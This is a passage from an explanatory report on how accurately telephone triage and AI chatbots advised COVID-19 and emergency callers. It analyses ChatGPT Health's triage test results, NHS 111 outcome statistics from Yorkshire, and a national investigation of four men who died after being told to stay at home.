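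People can now describe their symptoms in their own words to a large language model instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it between 9 and 11 January in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. According to their log, it was running on GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with test results and examination findings and one without. They then varied details such as the patient's race and sex to make 16 variants of each version, or 960 prompts in all. The results below are for the half of the prompts that had a single correct answer on a four-step scale. Under-triage means advice less urgent than the doctors' answer, and over-triage means advice more urgent.

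| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

The 51.6% under-triage rate drew a lot of attention, but it comes from only two scenarios. The chatbot under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It made no such error in 128 answers about a separate set of four unmistakable emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta). Across all six emergencies, the rate is 17%. The chatbot recognised dramatic emergencies but usually missed the asthma attack, which was still developing, and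 this pattern matters more than the average.

None of the scenarios was COVID-19, but the asthma case was close. In the version with measurements, the patient had an oxygen saturation of 93–94% and had used an inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. The chatbot repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Judging patients by how well they seem to be coping fails in silent hypoxia, where oxygen is low but the patient doesn't feel short of breath.

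For a crowded health service, sending people to a doctor unnecessarily would matter just as much as missing those who need care. When a patient could safely stay at home, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor 95.3% of the time if the prompt contained no test results and 34.4% of the time if it did. These figures come from only four scenarios, but someone at home with a cough usually has no test results, so a tool that behaved this way in a pandemic would not relieve the health service.

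OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British magazine for GPs. The prompts were artificial in that they required a single letter from A to D, told the chatbot to rely only on the message and discouraged it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this format affected the results in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic variant of all 60 case versions to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompts, the models' answers fell within the acceptable range 81.8% of the time, close to the 80.0% that ChatGPT Health scored on the same cases.

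On the four asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, the six models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original format. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the same facts as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, then fell to 21% when the models again had to pick a letter. More natural conversation therefore did not improve the results, contrary to what OpenAI's objection might suggest. But every free-text answer scored as under-triage advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the researchers counted as 24 to 48 hours because the scale had no same-day option. Many of the free-text answers also told patients to check something first and go to hospital if it was abnormal, but the scoring could not reflect this because the test ended after one reply.

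The doctor who audited a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe. The researchers then re-examined 15 answers where the doctor's rating had fallen outside the original study's accepted range or had differed from those of both language models that did the scoring. The urgency that the doctor considered appropriate fell within the accepted range for only six of them. Because the researchers picked these 15 for disagreement, the result does not measure how often clinicians and the answer key differ in general. But it shows that some of the key's answers are open to dispute, so a gap of a few percentage points between two chatbots may reflect the key as much as the chatbots. The results make the 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies, but they do not overturn ChatGPT Health's missed asthma attacks, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not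 test ChatGPT Health.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written psychiatric cases. In 23 emergency trials, the chatbots rated the case as less urgent than they should have. They reported high confidence in all 23, as they did in nearly every other answer, so a service could not have used those confidence ratings to pick out the cases that a nurse should check.

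There is less evidence from real users, and it measures how they respond to the advice rather than whether the advice is right. Xi (2026), in the research digest 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that compared what patients intended to do before and after using an AI symptom checker, and what care they then sought. Patients were less uncertain afterwards, and their use of health care was more appropriate. This suggests that people act on such advice, which tests on written cases cannot show. It also makes wrong advice more dangerous, because a patient who has been falsely reassured may be slower to ask for help.

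## How many seriously ill callers did telephone triage leave at home?

The fullest records of what happened to real callers come from Yorkshire, in the north of England. Marincowitz and colleagues followed 40,261 adults there who rang NHS 111 with suspected COVID-19 between 18 March and 29 June 2020. Of the 1,200 who became seriously ill or died, telephone triage had marked 310 as not urgent, about one in four.

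The Yorkshire Ambulance Service, which runs the line for a region of more than five million people, supplied the call records. NHS Digital matched the callers to emergency department visits, hospital and intensive care records and death registrations, so the researchers also learned what happened to people who never rang back. They judged triage by each person's first call in the period. The median age was 47. Nobody knows how many of the callers had COVID-19, because unrestricted testing outside hospital began only on 18 May, but call handlers also had to triage people without knowing who had it.

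Of the 1,200 people with a serious outcome (3% of callers), 910 died within 30 days and 425 had treatment to support failing organs, so some are in both groups. A triage decision counted as not urgent if it called for anything slower than a clinical assessment within four hours.

### Working through the numbers

| First call | Serious outcome | No serious outcome | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
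| Urgent | 890 (true positives) | 15,035 (false positives) | 15,925 |
| Not urgent | 310 (false negatives) | 24,025 (true negatives) | 24,335 |
| Total | 1,200 | 39,060 | 40,260 |

The total is one short because the researchers rounded their counts to the nearest five for privacy. The three measures of accuracy follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is 890 ÷ 1,200, or 74.2%.
- Specificity is 24,025 ÷ 39,060, or 61.5%.
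- Negative predictive value is 24,025 ÷ 24,335, or 98.7%.

A caller whom triage marked as not urgent therefore had a 1.3% risk of a serious outcome, or about 1 in 78. The risk was this low, even though triage missed a quarter of the serious cases, because few callers became seriously ill. Out of 1,000 callers like these, 30 will become seriously ill, and triage marks 22 of them as urgent and misses 8. It also marks as not urgent about 597 of the 970 who will not become seriously ill. The 8 missed cases are therefore 1.3% of the roughly 605 callers marked as not urgent.

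If the line had told every caller to stay at home, the risk would have been 3%. If it had chosen the same number of non-urgent callers at random, that group would have included about 725 of the serious cases instead of 310. Triage did separate callers by risk, which was 5.6% in the urgent group, more than four times as high as in the non-urgent group.

The 15,035 false positives overstate the number of needless alarms. Within 30 days, 4,490 of the callers went into hospital, but only 840 of them were among the 1,200 with a serious outcome. The other 3,650 or so survived without organ support, so the table counts them as having no serious outcome, although many presumably needed the bed. Marincowitz and colleagues also counted false alarms more narrowly, as urgent callers who had no serious outcome and never went to hospital. These made up 24.9% of the cohort, or about 10,000 people. The narrow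 definition of a serious outcome also leaves some misses out of the 310, such as a caller who was advised to stay at home and later spent a week on a ward with an oxygen mask.

### The effect of sicker callers

The negative predictive value depends on how common serious illness is among the people who ring. If *p* is the share of callers who will have a serious outcome, the risk among those marked as not urgent is

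*p*(1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

Here is the result with sensitivity and specificity fixed at the Yorkshire values:

| Callers with a serious outcome | Missed per 1,000 callers | Risk among those marked not urgent | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 3% (Yorkshire) | 8 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 13 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 26 | 4.5% | 95.5% |

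If 10% of callers were seriously ill, the same questions with the same accuracy would leave people at home with a risk of about 1 in 22. A health service can raise that share unintentionally. From June 2020, the public in England was advised to try 111 online before ringing. If mainly people with mild symptoms went online instead, the remaining callers were sicker on average, and a "not urgent" assessment by telephone became less safe. Vaccination would have had the opposite effect.

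In practice, accuracy would change with how sick the callers are, because the sickest are often the easiest to recognise and services that expect sicker callers use more cautious rules. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) followed 12,653 adults in the same region who rang 999, the emergency number, with suspected COVID-19. Their median age was 66, and 11.1% had a serious outcome. The 999 call handlers used a different script and sent an ambulance to 84% of callers. Sensitivity was 95%, but specificity was 17.2%.

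Even so, 70 of the 2,000 people who got no ambulance (3.5%) died or needed organ support. The 999 line missed one serious case in 20 and the 111 line missed one in four, yet 999 callers who got no ambulance faced nearly three times the risk that non-urgent 111 callers did. If the 999 line had been only as accurate as the 111 line, the risk for those left without an ambulance would have been about 5%.

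The risk remained even when ambulance crews saw patients in person. In *Emergency Prehospital Care and Shielding*, an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Snooks, Porter and Kingston (2024) put it at 7.9% among people whom crews attended but did not take to hospital.

### Self-care or a later assessment

Not all of the 310 had advice simply to look after themselves. The researchers' breakdown of first-call dispositions shows how the risk rose with the urgency of the advice:

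| Disposition | Callers | Serious outcomes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 12,925 | 85 | 0.7% |
| Non-urgent GP assessment | 880 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Non-urgent COVID-19 assessment | 10,510 | 215 | 2.0% |
| Urgent COVID-19 assessment | 11,235 | 395 | 3.5% |
| Urgent GP assessment | 555 | 45 | 8.1% |
| Ambulance | 3,955 | 450 | 11.4% |

(The urgent rows add up to 180 fewer callers than the urgent total, a gap that the paper does not explain.)

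Callers whom triage referred for a non-urgent COVID-19 assessment had three times the risk of those assigned to self-care, and they made up more than two thirds of the misses. The 74% sensitivity therefore depends partly on the researchers' decision to group these callers with those in self-care. If the researchers had counted them all as urgent, sensitivity would have been 92% and specificity 35%.

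The data record what the call handler recommended, but not whether the assessment took place or how soon. National figures give some reason for doubt. Snooks and colleagues report that callers abandoned 35.6% of the calls that the separate COVID-19 response line passed to a clinical queue in March 2020, and 9.5% in April.

Clinicians can also miss seriously ill callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,946 calls to NHS 111 in the north-west between April 2019 and October 2020, about every kind of complaint. A call handler assessed each caller first, then a clinician, typically a nurse, reassessed them by telephone. Of the patients who went into hospital within 24 hours, the call handlers had marked 94.1% as needing care within six hours, and the clinicians 81.5%. However, the clinicians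 raised far fewer false alarms.

The comparison is biased in the call handlers' favour because it includes only calls they passed on to a clinician and omits any serious case they sent straight to self-care. More troublingly, the odds that a clinician had given a non-urgent disposition to a patient who soon needed a hospital bed varied about 16-fold between clinicians near the two ends of the range, so a patient's safety may have depended a good deal on which clinician rang back.

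Video might help. The Yorkshire Ambulance Service tried it in 2020 for some callers to 999. Snooks and colleagues report that, among callers who stayed at home with advice, 7.5% of those assessed by video contacted the service again within 24 hours, compared with 17.5% of those assessed by telephone. But the video group had only 212 people, and staff chose whom to assess by video, so the groups may have differed from the start.

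### Is a later deterioration a triage error?

A 30-day follow-up is long for a disease that could turn dangerous in the second week. Of the 1,200 serious outcomes, 320 happened within three days of the first call, and triage had a sensitivity of 81.4% for these, missing about 60. The other 250 or so missed patients died or first needed organ support more than three days after the call, and some of them may have had nothing worse than a cough and a fever when they rang. No script could have identified those patients. They needed clear safety-netting, or somebody to check on them a few days later.

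The date of the outcome does not show which misses were avoidable. A patient who died on the sixth day may already have had low oxygen on the first without feeling breathless, or may have described symptoms that the script underweighted. Telling which happened requires a recording of the call, but the researchers had only its coded result.

Some of the 310 may not have been mistakes. Snooks and colleagues point out that a decision against an emergency response can reflect the patient's own wishes, or the limits of what a hospital could do for someone already very ill. At least 195 of the 1,200 were over 65 and severely frail. About 330 of the 910 deaths had a cause other than COVID-19, and some of those people were probably close to death whatever the line advised. Marincowitz and colleagues could not identify such cases, so 310 is an upper limit on the serious outcomes, as they defined them,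 that a better first call could have marked as urgent.

The rules also changed during the study. Until 2 June 2020, sensitivity was 73.2% and specificity 62.7%. With the versions of NHS Pathways used for the rest of the month, sensitivity rose to 85.7% and specificity fell to 51.5%. Those versions added loss of taste or smell as a symptom, which helps to recognise the infection but is little guide to its severity. Greater caution is a simpler explanation for the higher sensitivity, since the share of callers marked as urgent rose from 38% to 49%. The later sensitivity estimate is based on only 98 serious outcomes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 76.9% to 91.7%.

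### Repeat calls and diabetes

The researchers compared the seriously ill patients whom triage missed with those it correctly marked as urgent, adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, medicines, smoking and deprivation. The strongest predictor of a miss was the number of times a person had contacted the line. Compared with a single contact, the odds ratio for a miss was 1.77 for two contacts and 4.02 for three or more. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a seriously ill patient who contacted the line once had a 25% chance of being classed as non-urgent (odds of one to three), a similar patient with three or more contacts would have a chance of about 57%.

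The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.68 to 9.65, because only about 25 of the seriously ill patients had three or more contacts. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed. The researchers judged the triage on the first call but counted every contact in the study period, including later ones. A person who was told to stay at home and then felt worse had more reason to ring again than one who got an ambulance straight away.

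They partly dealt with this by repeating the analysis using the last call before the serious outcome. The odds ratios were then 1.96 for two contacts and 7.78 for three or more (interval 1.02 to 59.43 for the latter). Patients who called repeatedly therefore seem to have been more likely to get a non-urgent answer even on their last call.

The odds ratio compares only people who became seriously ill. Among all callers, 2.9% of those with one contact had a serious outcome, compared with 4.0% of those with two and 3.3% of those with three or more. Before any adjustment for age, frequent callers were therefore not much more likely than other callers to have a serious outcome. But when frequent callers did become seriously ill, it was more likely that their case had been judged not urgent.

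Health services had known for years that repeated calls were a warning sign. Primary Care 24's *Repeat Out-of-Hours Calls About the Same Patient in a Short Time Period* (2020), a staff procedure from an English out-of-hours service, traces the idea to the 2007 Penny Campbell enquiry, which noted that patients who ring several times in a short period should be offered an examination in person. Pulse's *Frequent NHS 111 callers will be given priority GP appointments* describes NHS 111 contract terms that required a GP appointment within the hour, or an assessment for an ambulance, for patients who called more than three times in 96 hours. NHS Digital's *What is the Repeat Caller Service?* describes software that checks each new call against earlier ones. Anyone who has already rung twice in the past 96 hours should at least be passed to a clinician.

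Such a rule works better for an illness that develops over a weekend than for COVID-19. The service deletes its records after 96 hours, so a patient who rang on the second, fifth and ninth days of illness would not have triggered the rule. Keeping records for longer would have helped only some of the people whom triage missed. At most about 145 of the 1,200 seriously ill patients had contacted the line more than once, so at least 165 of the 310 misses were people with a single recorded contact. These records exclude unanswered calls.

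Diabetes also predicted a miss (odds ratio 1.66). It raised the risk of a serious outcome by a similar factor (1.62), so triage gave it too little weight. Triage gave chronic lung disease too much weight. A quarter of all callers had it, and so did about a quarter of those who became seriously ill, which suggests that it added little risk on its own. But among people who came to no serious harm, those with lung disease were more likely to be false alarms. Marincowitz and colleagues suspect that early guidance, based on influenza, put too much emphasis on the lungs.

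A service could have corrected both weights if it had known about them in time. But obtaining and analysing routine NHS data took so long that, according to Snooks and colleagues, the results came too late to improve triage in the later waves. The researchers could not test whether triage missed some ethnic groups more often, because the records lacked ethnicity for 22% of callers and 34% of those with a serious outcome.

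### "Reliably identified"

The National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funded the study, states in a plain-English summary on NIHR Evidence that the Yorkshire service "reliably identified people with COVID-19 who needed urgent care" and that triage missed 1 in 100. Marincowitz and colleagues described the same result more cautiously, as "a small but non-negligible risk" of serious deterioration.

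The two descriptions do not agree. Sensitivity measures how well a service identifies people who need urgent care, and a service that fails to mark one in four of them as urgent is not reliable in the ordinary sense. The 1 in 100 figure, rounded down from 1.3%, is the risk among callers marked as not urgent. It is the right figure for a caller deciding how worried to be, but it is low mainly because few callers overall became seriously ill.

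NIHR Evidence adds that in-person assessments miss a similar proportion. Marincowitz and colleagues say that the accuracy was comparable to that of emergency department triage, and that it may have been the best possible without a pulse, a temperature or an oxygen reading. That is a fair defence of the call handlers, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. In a survey that the researchers cite in their study of 999 calls, most emergency doctors would send home a patient with chest pain, after an examination and tests, only if the risk of a major heart problem was 1% or less.

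Telephone triage carried this risk but reduced the health service's urgent work. Marincowitz and colleagues estimate that without it, Yorkshire would have had to provide about 61 more ambulances or urgent assessments a day for every million people. Dividing their published count of 24,335 non-urgent callers by 104 days and a population of 5.5 million gives a lower figure, about 43. Both calculations assume that all these callers would otherwise have received an urgent response, but some would have stayed at home without ringing anyone.

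## How did people come to harm after being told to stay at home?

The Yorkshire records show how many seriously ill callers telephone triage marked as not urgent, but not what anyone said on the calls. A national investigation looked more closely at four men in England who rang NHS 111 in March and April 2020, were advised to stay at home and later died of COVID-19. Three of them spoke to a clinician at least once before they reached hospital or died, so the fixed scripts are only part of the explanation.

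The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) finished its report in September 2022. HSSIB replaced HSIB a year later and now publishes the report. Benneyworth (2024) describes HSIB as functionally independent in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, but HSIB reported on its own performance to NHS England, which commissions the 111 service.

### The Covid-19 Response Service

The NHS opened the Covid-19 Response Service (CRS) on 5 March 2020 as a separate telephone line for people with symptoms. The investigators heard conflicting accounts of the date, but an update from 13 March suggests it was running by then. Callers dialled 111 and chose the CRS from a recorded menu. Private companies supplied nearly 6,000 call handlers, under contracts the government had signed in case of a flu pandemic. The call handlers had no clinical qualification and no training in NHS Pathways, the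 program behind the ordinary 111 line. They used a paper booklet for the first weeks, then read out the questions from the coronavirus assessment on 111 online, so callers got the same result as they would have by filling in the web form themselves.

The script had three outcomes:

- Callers with no cough and no high temperature did not need to speak to anyone.
- Callers who needed further assessment went into a queue for the ordinary 111 service, with a warning to hang up and ring 999 if they felt faint or could not speak in sentences.
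- Other callers had to stay at home, away from other people, for at least seven days or until their symptoms had gone.

Callers could reach a clinician only if they answered yes when asked whether they were so ill that they had stopped all their usual daily activities. In the simulations by Mansab and colleagues, this question kept a feverish 72-year-old at home. The CRS script had no question about other illnesses, so a caller with diabetes who could still do some housework got the same advice as a healthy 25-year-old.

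This design came from influenza planning. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, a similar service assessed 2.7 million people in 204 days. "No one thought it wouldn't be flu," the UK Health Security Agency told the investigators. On 13 March 2020 the ordinary 111 service added a question about diabetes and heart and lung conditions. The CRS never added one, although its script changed in other ways as the list of recognised symptoms grew.

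At first, a CRS call handler who wanted a clinician's opinion had to keep the caller on hold and try to transfer the call. Clinical staff also walked the floor of the call centres to answer questions, but there were often too few of them. From 1 April, call handlers could put callers in a queue for the Covid-19 Clinical Assessment Service, where about 3,500 clinicians rang people back.

### Vincenzo: nine calls in ten days

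Vincenzo, who was 62 and had diabetes, fell ill on 17 March 2020. He or his family called 111 nine times over the next ten days and got through three times, according to the CRS contract manager's records.

| Date in March | Calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | No answer |
| 18 | 1 | No answer |
| 19 | 3 | No answer to the first two. On the third, the family say, a call handler heard that he had diabetes and advised paracetamol and staying at home |
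| 22 | 2 | No answer to the first. After the second, a clinician rang back within an hour and advised him to stay at home, and to ring his GP if he got worse |
| 23 | 1 | His son got through, but the call dealt with the son's own symptoms and his mother's |
| 26 | 1 | No answer. His wife rang 999 four minutes later |

The family say they chose the COVID-19 option, but all three answered calls went to the ordinary 111 service. This should have helped him, because the ordinary service was supposed to refer anyone with COVID-19 symptoms and diabetes to a clinician. The family say it did not do so on 19 March. The provider found no record of that call and assumed the caller had hung up before anyone answered, which the family firmly deny.

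On 22 March a clinician assessed him without readings of his pulse, temperature or oxygen level. When the family rang the GP, as the clinician had advised, the surgery told them to ring 111.

The family also say that call handlers would discuss only two people on each call. The contract manager and NHS Digital told the investigators that there was no such limit, although each person needed a separate assessment. By 23 March three members of the household were ill. After a long wait in the queue, the family believed they had to leave one of them out of the call.

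When paramedics reached Vincenzo on 26 March, he was taking 28 breaths a minute, had an oxygen saturation of 94% and could not speak in full sentences. Neither his breathing rate nor his oxygen saturation would have met the WHO's later cut-offs for severe disease. According to the family, the crew called his oxygen "borderline", said they had already seen 13 far sicker patients that day, and hesitated to take him to hospital. They left for the hospital with him about 50 minutes after arriving, and he died there on 1 April. The investigators could not interview the crew. If the family's account is right, the crew were comparing him with their other patients, and they could not tell from that whether he was about to get worse.

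### Ali: the cancelled ambulance

Ali was 66 and had diabetes and high blood pressure. He had coughed for three weeks but became unwell only on 6 April. Over the next few days, he and his wife called 111 three times. Each call went to the ordinary service, and a clinician rang back each time.

A clinician first called him back after 12 hours and advised him to drink fluids and take paracetamol. Two days later he rang again. This time a clinician called back after six hours, told him to stop taking his blood pressure tablets and started him on an antibiotic, but did not arrange for anyone to examine him.

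On the third call, on 9 April, the script gave a more cautious answer than the clinician did. Based on Ali's symptoms, it recommended a category 3 ambulance, which should reach at least nine in ten patients within two hours. But a clinician had to confirm that he needed it, a check that NHS Pathways had added on 30 March at the request of NHS England's ambulance team. The clinician decided that Ali could stay at home. He collapsed later that day, his wife rang 999, and the paramedics declared him dead when they arrived. Clinicians were also less cautious than call handlers in the much larger set of calls that Sexton and colleagues studied.

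The investigators asked a GP and an expert in conversation to listen to recordings of Ali's calls. On his first call, Ali could not say whether he had a condition that could make an infection very serious until the call handler gave examples. By the last recorded call he sounded breathless, and the call handler had to repeat almost every question before asking to speak to his wife. Call handlers must enter an answer to each question before the program moves to the next. Ali's inability to answer was a sign of how ill he was, but the program could not take it into account unless somebody noticed.

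The GP thought the design of the system might have prevented the clinician from realising how ill Ali was. Ali received advice about what to do if he got worse, and he and his wife followed it by ringing back, but the service did not respond urgently enough. The clinician explained that he had been assessing many patients with respiratory symptoms at that point in the pandemic.

### Dr C and Patrick

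Of the four, only Dr C, a 45-year-old with type 2 diabetes, is known from a recording to have used the CRS. He rang on 16 March 2020 and waited for a clinician but did not get through. The next morning he rang again and said he had been ill for five days, had got worse and was now short of breath. The call handler did not work through the script and, after 20 minutes on hold, advised him to dial 119, a line that gave no clinical advice.

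His partner then rang 111, reached the ordinary service and arranged a clinical call back for later that day. Dr C told the clinician that he had diabetes, that he had become much worse overnight and that he could not sleep because he "couldn't breathe properly". When the clinician asked whether he had to fight for breath, he said his breathing was sometimes laboured but he would not put it that strongly. The clinician replied "That's good" and wrote in the notes that Dr C had no difficulty breathing.

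The clinician also asked whether Dr C had travelled abroad or been in contact with a confirmed case, and he had done neither. These were standard questions at the time, but without community testing, few of the people who might have infected him could have been confirmed cases. He did mention that others at his choir practice had fallen ill. The clinician diagnosed a chest infection, prescribed antibiotics and an inhaler, and advised him to ring 999 if he had any breathing problems. He had just described breathing problems, so the advice did not make clear when he should call.

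The following evening his partner rang 999. An ambulance arrived an hour and 42 minutes later, and Dr C died in hospital on 3 April. National guidance on the warning signs of severe COVID-19 did not circulate widely until 19 March, after the clinician had assessed him.

Patrick, aged 60, had multiple sclerosis and worked as a deputy manager on a COVID-19 ward. He went home with a cough on 2 April and tested positive two days later. His partner says he spoke to 111 twice on 7 April and once on 10 April, and each time 111 told him to look after himself at home. On the last call, although he was getting worse, 111 also told him he had been ill long enough to stop isolating. The isolation period was meant to protect other people, and it ended at about the time patients were most likely to deteriorate. On 11 April, a nurse he worked with told him to call an ambulance immediately. He died on 19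 April.

Patrick's first call went to the ordinary service and the other two to the CRS. The providers supplied no recordings and could not confirm that he had spoken to anyone. According to the log, the calls lasted 8 to 11 minutes, but that could include time in a queue.

### Which failures mattered most?

The CRS script was clearly flawed because it left out other illnesses, but that omission can explain the advice given in at most one of these cases, Patrick's. Vincenzo's and Ali's answered calls never went through the CRS, and Dr C was already trying to reach a clinician when the CRS sent him elsewhere. A question about diabetes would have helped other callers, but these three men told 111 staff that they had diabetes and still stayed at home.

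The larger problems arose after a patient reached a clinician. Many clinicians had come out of retirement and might not have practised for up to three years. Those who joined the Covid-19 Clinical Assessment Service told the investigators that they had been trained on the computer system but had received little clinical training, and they set up informal networks to share what they learned about the virus. Clinicians had no standard framework for assessing these patients remotely. They could book a patient in for an examination only if an appointment was already available. They had no oxygen reading unless the patient owned an oximeter, and the conversation expert thought the recorded calls relied too much on patients' own descriptions of their breathlessness.

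Clinicians also told the investigators that patients may have needed to be sicker than before to be examined or admitted to hospital, although no written instruction called for this. Nobody had decided how much extra risk a patient at home should bear, so each clinician had to judge it alone while hearing every day about full hospitals.

The investigators found no evidence that routing calls to the wrong service changed the advice callers received. Ordinary 111 call handlers could ask about more symptoms and about other illnesses, so callers may have been better off with them. But the misrouting harmed the system as a whole, because it added COVID-19 calls to a line meant to be kept clear for other callers, and staff there could not transfer callers back. The number of misrouted calls is unknown.

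Unanswered calls delayed Vincenzo's care. Weekly calls to 111 rose from 300,000–350,000 to 800,000 during March 2020, and the service answered only about half of that month's calls. The public also received conflicting instructions. The health service asked people with symptoms to ring 111 rather than their GP, but on 12 and 16 March the Prime Minister asked them to use the internet instead of ringing 111.

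Call handlers usually could not see a caller's medical history. A record would have answered the question Ali found so difficult in his first call. It would have helped less where the patient mentioned diabetes and nobody acted on it. Without a history, call handlers depended on callers to notice a change and ring back, which made safety-netting more important.

Advice about when to ring back was often unclear, and the wording of the script may have discouraged people from doing so. Until the end of March 2020, call handlers who advised self-care told callers that the problem "can be safely looked after at home". On 30 March NHS Pathways changed this to a statement that "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home", because more people would have to stay there as the epidemic grew. The new wording referred to the needs of the health service instead of the patient's safety, so it could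 apply even to someone who was not safe at home. Two days later, NHS Pathways added a list of symptoms to watch for. Text messages telling people they had tested positive explained the isolation rules and linked to an NHS page, but did not themselves list any warning signs.

Focus group members said the public message to stay at home had made some people reluctant to ring again. That effect is hard to see in the four cases, since all four men or their families rang repeatedly. The message may instead have affected the men by putting pressure on clinicians to keep patients at home, as the investigators suggest in Dr C's case.

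Rapid changes to the triage scripts also caused errors. NHS Pathways issued 35 releases in 2020, compared with six or seven in a normal year. One of them, on 31 March, corrected a mistake in the COVID-19 pathway so that callers over 65 would get a full set of questions about breathlessness. Updates often arrived late in the day. Staff sometimes learned of a change from the Prime Minister's televised announcements and had to improvise until the new script came.

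### The missing recordings

Missing recordings made it impossible to find out what had gone wrong on several calls and removed a routine way to spot unsafe advice while the service was running, though they probably did not harm the four men directly. The standard 111 contract required providers to record every call. One provider had opened an overflow extension so that staff could sit further apart, and did not set it to record until May 2020. Vincenzo's call of 22 March came through that extension. Some clinicians working remotely did not know how to switch on recording.

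The evidence on recording in the CRS is contradictory. The contract manager told the investigators at one point that early contracts did not specifically require recording, and at another that they did. One provider recorded nothing until 7 April because it assumed the terms were the same as for the old influenza service, where recording was an optional extra that cost more. HSSIB's report is inconsistent about whether the investigators received one CRS recording or none, although it quotes from Dr C's recording.

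When a recording is missing, the families' memories and the providers' logs often disagree, and there is no way to tell which is right. A missing record is weak evidence that no conversation took place, because the same services are known to have failed to record some calls.

### What four cases can prove

The investigators found the four cases through two focus groups, which they advertised mainly on social media to people who wanted to describe their experience of 111, and chose cases that illustrated the groups' complaints. People with a bad experience were more likely to come forward, and all four patients died. These cases therefore cannot show how often 111 gave dangerous advice. The Yorkshire study's count of missed cases is far better evidence of that. The sample also leaves out callers who had the same symptoms, got the same advice and recovered, so it cannot show how many false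 alarms a more cautious service would have raised.

The cases also cannot show that any of the four would have survived with earlier treatment. Ali's is the strongest case for an avoidable delay, because the script required an ambulance on the day he died. But nobody knows whether it would have arrived before he collapsed or what the hospital could have done.

However, four cases are enough to prove that particular safeguards could fail. A single case can show that a GP surgery and a telephone line could each refer a family to the other, or that a clinician could cancel an ambulance for a man too ill to answer questions. A study of coded dispositions would record the first failure only as self-care.

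To find out how common the failures were, the investigators asked NHS England how many callers with an underlying illness had received a clinical call back and how many had been advised to look after themselves. The data contained inaccuracies, lacked the necessary detail and left out the CRS, and the investigation stopped for several months as a result. The investigators also wanted to examine the effect of ethnicity, but four cases were too few to show whether it had one. Three of the four men came from ethnic minorities. None of the families felt that this had directly affected the service they received, though Ali's family asked whether call handlers had been trained to deal with differences in language.

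### The recommendations and the Inquiry

HSIB formally recommended that NHS England require call recording in the contracts of any additional service, as it is in contracts for the ordinary 111 line, and review the risks of relying more heavily on telephone triage in a national emergency. HSIB also suggested checking that scripts do not deter seriously ill people from ringing back, considering in-person examinations for callers with other illnesses, and stating openly when the health service has decided to accept more risk.

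In its January 2023 response to the recommendation on telephone triage, published by HSSIB, NHS England promised to work with partners to review risks "following national healthcare emergency response" and to apply the lessons where relevant. It set no date and named no change to the service. A spokesperson had earlier defended 111 in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news item, saying that it answered over two million calls in March 2020, that 111 and the CRS referred more than half a million patients for further clinical assessment, and that call handlers followed official guidance. The first figure is higher than the roughly 1.5 million answered calls implied by HSIB's report, perhaps because the counts cover different services. The defence of the call handlers is mostly fair, but it doesn't address the criticism of the guidance they had to follow.

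The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the health service on 19 March 2026. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded that 111 services could not cope with demand, according to the Inquiry's news release *We coped, but only just* (2026). Rayo's *'We coped, but only just'* reported that many callers waited for over an hour. Hallett also found that the slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" may have led people to think health care was closed, and so contributed to a fall in hospital attendances, even for heart attacks.

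In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, Hallett called remote GP consultations "far from ideal". She said they may have missed some conditions and did not suit some patients, including deaf people and those whose first language was not English. She was describing general practice, but 111 clinicians had the same difficulty and usually did not know the patient.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, Hallett recommended that the four governments of the UK plan extra capacity for 111, 999 and hospitals, with enough trained staff to expand quickly. She also called for compatible care records and for data systems that can quickly identify who is most at risk from a new disease. With more staff, Vincenzo might have got an answer on the first day he rang, and a linked record could have alerted a call handler to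 Ali's diabetes. Neither measure would have given the clinicians who rang back an oxygen reading, or guidance on how much risk they could accept on a patient's behalf.

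## What should trigger escalation for a patient at home?

Unlike the clinicians who rang Vincenzo and Ali, remote monitoring schemes had agreed rules for escalation, based on a patient's answers, oxygen readings or both. Clinicians wrote these rules in advance and had to consider their own workload, because every extra alert meant another telephone call.

### The two questions in COVID Watch

Penn Medicine invited its first patient to COVID Watch, an automated text-message scheme, on 23 March 2020. Chaiyachati, Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Patient and clinician perspectives of a remote monitoring program for COVID-19*, describe how it worked:

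1. Twice a day for 14 days, a text asked whether the patient felt better, the same or worse than 12 hours earlier.
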